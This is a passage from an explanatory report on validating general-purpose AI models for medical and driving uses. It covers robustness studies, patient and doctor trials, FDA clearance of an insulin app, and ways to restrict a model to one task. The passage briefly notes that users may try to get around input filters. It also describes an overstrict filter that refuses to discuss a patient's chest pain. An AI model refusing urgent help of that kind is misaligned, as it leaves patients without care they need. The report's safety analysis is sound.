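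Relins and Birks doubt that defining a narrow use is enough. They would treat any product built on a general model as general, even if it is packaged for a narrow use, because it inherits the model's biases and its fluent but unreliable explanations. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools where feasible, and to pause operational use of general models until there is evidence for each task. Their main disagreement with Khlaaf is over whether limiting what a model does also limits how it can fail.

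### Whether broad training makes a model more robust

Supporters of general models argue that a network trained on a wide range of data will cope better when conditions change. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence. It compared CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a conventional classifier trained only on ImageNet. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet's own test photographs, but CLIP was more accurate on other images of the same classes.

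| Test images | Classifier trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76% | 76% |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 33% | 72% |
| Sketches | 25% | 60% |
| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 38% | 89% |

The advantage is large, although some of these images may not have been new to CLIP. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the robustness came from the diversity of the training images. CLIP had probably seen many sketches, since they are common on the internet. Images from a particular car's infrared camera are much rarer online, so CLIP may not have the same advantage on them.

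Adapting a broad model to one task can also make it less robust. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared retraining a whole network with retraining only its last layer, on ten datasets. Average accuracy after retraining the whole network was about two percentage points higher on familiar data but about seven points lower on shifted data. A developer who specialises a general model therefore has to measure its robustness again.

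In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models that accept both images and text on roughly 20,000 questions about road scenes, first with normal images, then with degraded images and with no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers without an image, apparently from general knowledge and hints in the questions. If most cars in a test drive straight on, a model can score well by always predicting that, but it would be dangerous in the rare scene where the car ahead swerves.

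Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving system now builds on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Part of that model draws on Google's Gemini. Waymo uses the large model to train smaller ones that run in the car, and a separate layer checks the paths they propose. Waymo's crash record is therefore some evidence that broad training is compatible with safety. It does not show that a general-purpose system can be validated, because the car has a single task, a defined operating area and hundreds of millions of miles of driving records.

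### What happens when patients and doctors use the models

High scores on medical questions have been a poor guide to how much a language model helps people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

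Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases respectively, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several the model offered. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures, so a developer who tests with simulations instead of people could greatly overestimate a product's safety.

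Access to a general-purpose model does not always improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

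*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, from 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model supplied by OpenAI, which took part in the study, reviewed the patient's record during the visit and warned the clinician of possible mistakes. Doctors who later examined a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Among patients who responded to a follow-up, 3.8% in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

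The three studies are compatible. In Nairobi, the clinics fitted the tool to their own work, and it commented on notes that a professional had already written. In Britain, untrained people had to decide what to tell the model and how to use its answer. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Rare errors would still be hard to measure in a more capable model. Nearly 40,000 visits are enough to measure common errors, but showing that a tool causes a fatal error in fewer than one visit in 100,000 would take about 300,000 visits without a fatal error.

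### What regulators have allowed

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced what it described as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The software helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. In September, however, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI.

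The contradiction probably arises because the two sides count different things. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model. It describes software in which a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings by voice, text or a connected meter, and the software applies the clinician's rule. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while fixed code calculates the dose.

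The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an existing insulin calculator. The review covered software testing and a study of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but no clinical study. A Stanford trial of an earlier voice assistant had only 32 participants. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 who used the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not use it. UpDoc's clearance is therefore good evidence that a regulator will accept a language model in a peripheral part of a conventional device, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model could choose a treatment.

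*Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA has given this designation to a model that drafts X-ray reports. The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* includes a 2026 clearance for an Aidoc tool that uses a foundation model to prioritise urgent cases. A pilot programme lets some companies, including one whose AI voice agent provides therapy by phone, collect data from patients before authorisation. General chatbots that people consult about their health mostly go unreviewed.

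The FDA's discussion paper outlines how the agency might assess medical devices that use generative AI, but it is not guidance and sets no requirements. The agency would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The paper ranks risk by how far a device acts on its own and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device that suggests a cream for poison ivy would rank low on both scales, while one that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke without supervision would rank high.

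The evaluation would resemble how medicine assesses doctors. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists ten subjects for laboratory tests. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when testers repeat or reword a question. Evidence from realistic use would follow. It could range from old patient records to a prospective trial, or come from running the device alongside normal care with its outputs hidden from staff.

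Comparing a model with a doctor has limits. A medical examination tests only a small part of what a doctor must know, and people accept this partly because doctors who pass tend to be competent at related tasks. The British experiment suggests that the same inference is unsafe for language models. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes the more basic criticism that the discussion paper does not explain how a developer should set the requirements that would determine a pass mark.

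The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, partly because large studies before launch can bankrupt a company. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make such trades. The trade seems reasonable for errors that are frequent, visible and easy to correct, such as a poorly worded reminder, but less so for rare fatal errors, because monitoring would detect them only after someone had died.

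### Restricting a general model to one task

Restricting the language model's role makes UpDoc easier to validate. The dosing code has a written specification, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove that it never exceeds the clinician's maximum. One of the language model's remaining jobs is to turn speech into numbers, each of which is right or wrong. Engineers can play it 3,000 representative conversations with known readings and count the mistakes. Relins and Birks' objection that general models have no standard of correctness therefore does not apply to this part of the task.

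The fixed code cannot check whether the facts it receives are true. Suppose a patient reports a blood-sugar reading of 70 and the model records 170. In US units, 70 is close to dangerously low, while 170 could justify more insulin. Both are plausible, so a range check would accept either, and the code would apply the correct rule to a false reading. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies this kind of error as the main remaining risk from the language model.

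If the model misrecords one reading in 1,000 and patients catch nine in ten mistakes when the app reads the number back, one wrong reading in 10,000 gets through. With 100,000 patients who each report one reading a day, that is ten wrong readings a day. Averaging several readings reduces the effect of each mistake. A connected meter avoids these mistakes because the reading doesn't pass through the language model.

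Restricting inputs gives the system a more stable operational profile, but the restrictions are imperfect too. If 1% of messages fall outside the permitted task and a filter stops 99% of those, one message in every 10,000 is still an out-of-scope message that reaches a model nobody has tested on such inputs. Some users will also try to get around the filter, and random testing does not bound how often people who deliberately search for failures will find them.

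A filter can also be too strict. If a patient mentions chest pain while reporting her blood sugar, she has left the permitted task, but it could be fatal if the software refuses to discuss it. The software has to recognise the emergency and direct her to help. Even a device with one narrow purpose therefore has to handle some situations outside that purpose, and its developer has to test whether it recognises emergencies that patients may describe in many different ways.

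Developers sometimes try to limit what a model does by writing the limits into its instructions. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such instructions are not enforceable constraints, and that the more authority a generative system has, the more it needs hard limits, tests under extreme conditions, monitoring and a fallback. A separate program can enforce a maximum dose, but it would not detect a missing warning in an otherwise correct summary.

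Freezing the model version keeps test results valid for longer. UpDoc's clearance includes a plan for later changes, such as new insulin products, languages and ways of entering data, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic. The published plan has no category for replacing the language model. Even with a frozen version, patients and their habits can change, and a supplier may eventually withdraw that version.

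Innolitics has proposed running a fixed set of tests every night on models that suppliers can change. With 3,000 tests, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would produce about 60 errors a night instead of 30, which is easy to notice. A rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 would produce an error on only about one night in four, so it could take weeks to detect.

Restrictions help least when the output is open-ended text, such as a diagnosis with reasons or a summary of a long illness. One suggestion in the FDA's paper is to compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. Reviewers who don't know who wrote each text would judge which is better, instead of looking for a single correct answer. If clinicians make a serious error in 2% of summaries, reviewing 3,000 summaries from each side would probably be enough to detect a device that makes a serious error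 in 3%. Comparing much lower error rates would require far more summaries and reviewers who almost never miss an error.

Having a doctor approve each text is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Relins and Birks argue that a reviewer can find a subtle error only by redoing much of the analysis, which removes most of the time saved. This is less true when checking is easier than writing, as when a summary links every statement to the original record, although the links do not show what the summary left out.

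Once a developer has restricted a general model this far, a narrow one might do the same job and be easier to test. To record blood sugar, the developer could use a simple speech recogniser that accepts only numbers. It could not invent advice, but it might fail when a patient hesitates, corrects herself or mentions chest pain. The developer could run both designs on the same recorded conversations and count wrong readings and missed emergencies. If the narrow design did as well, there would be little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of the general one.
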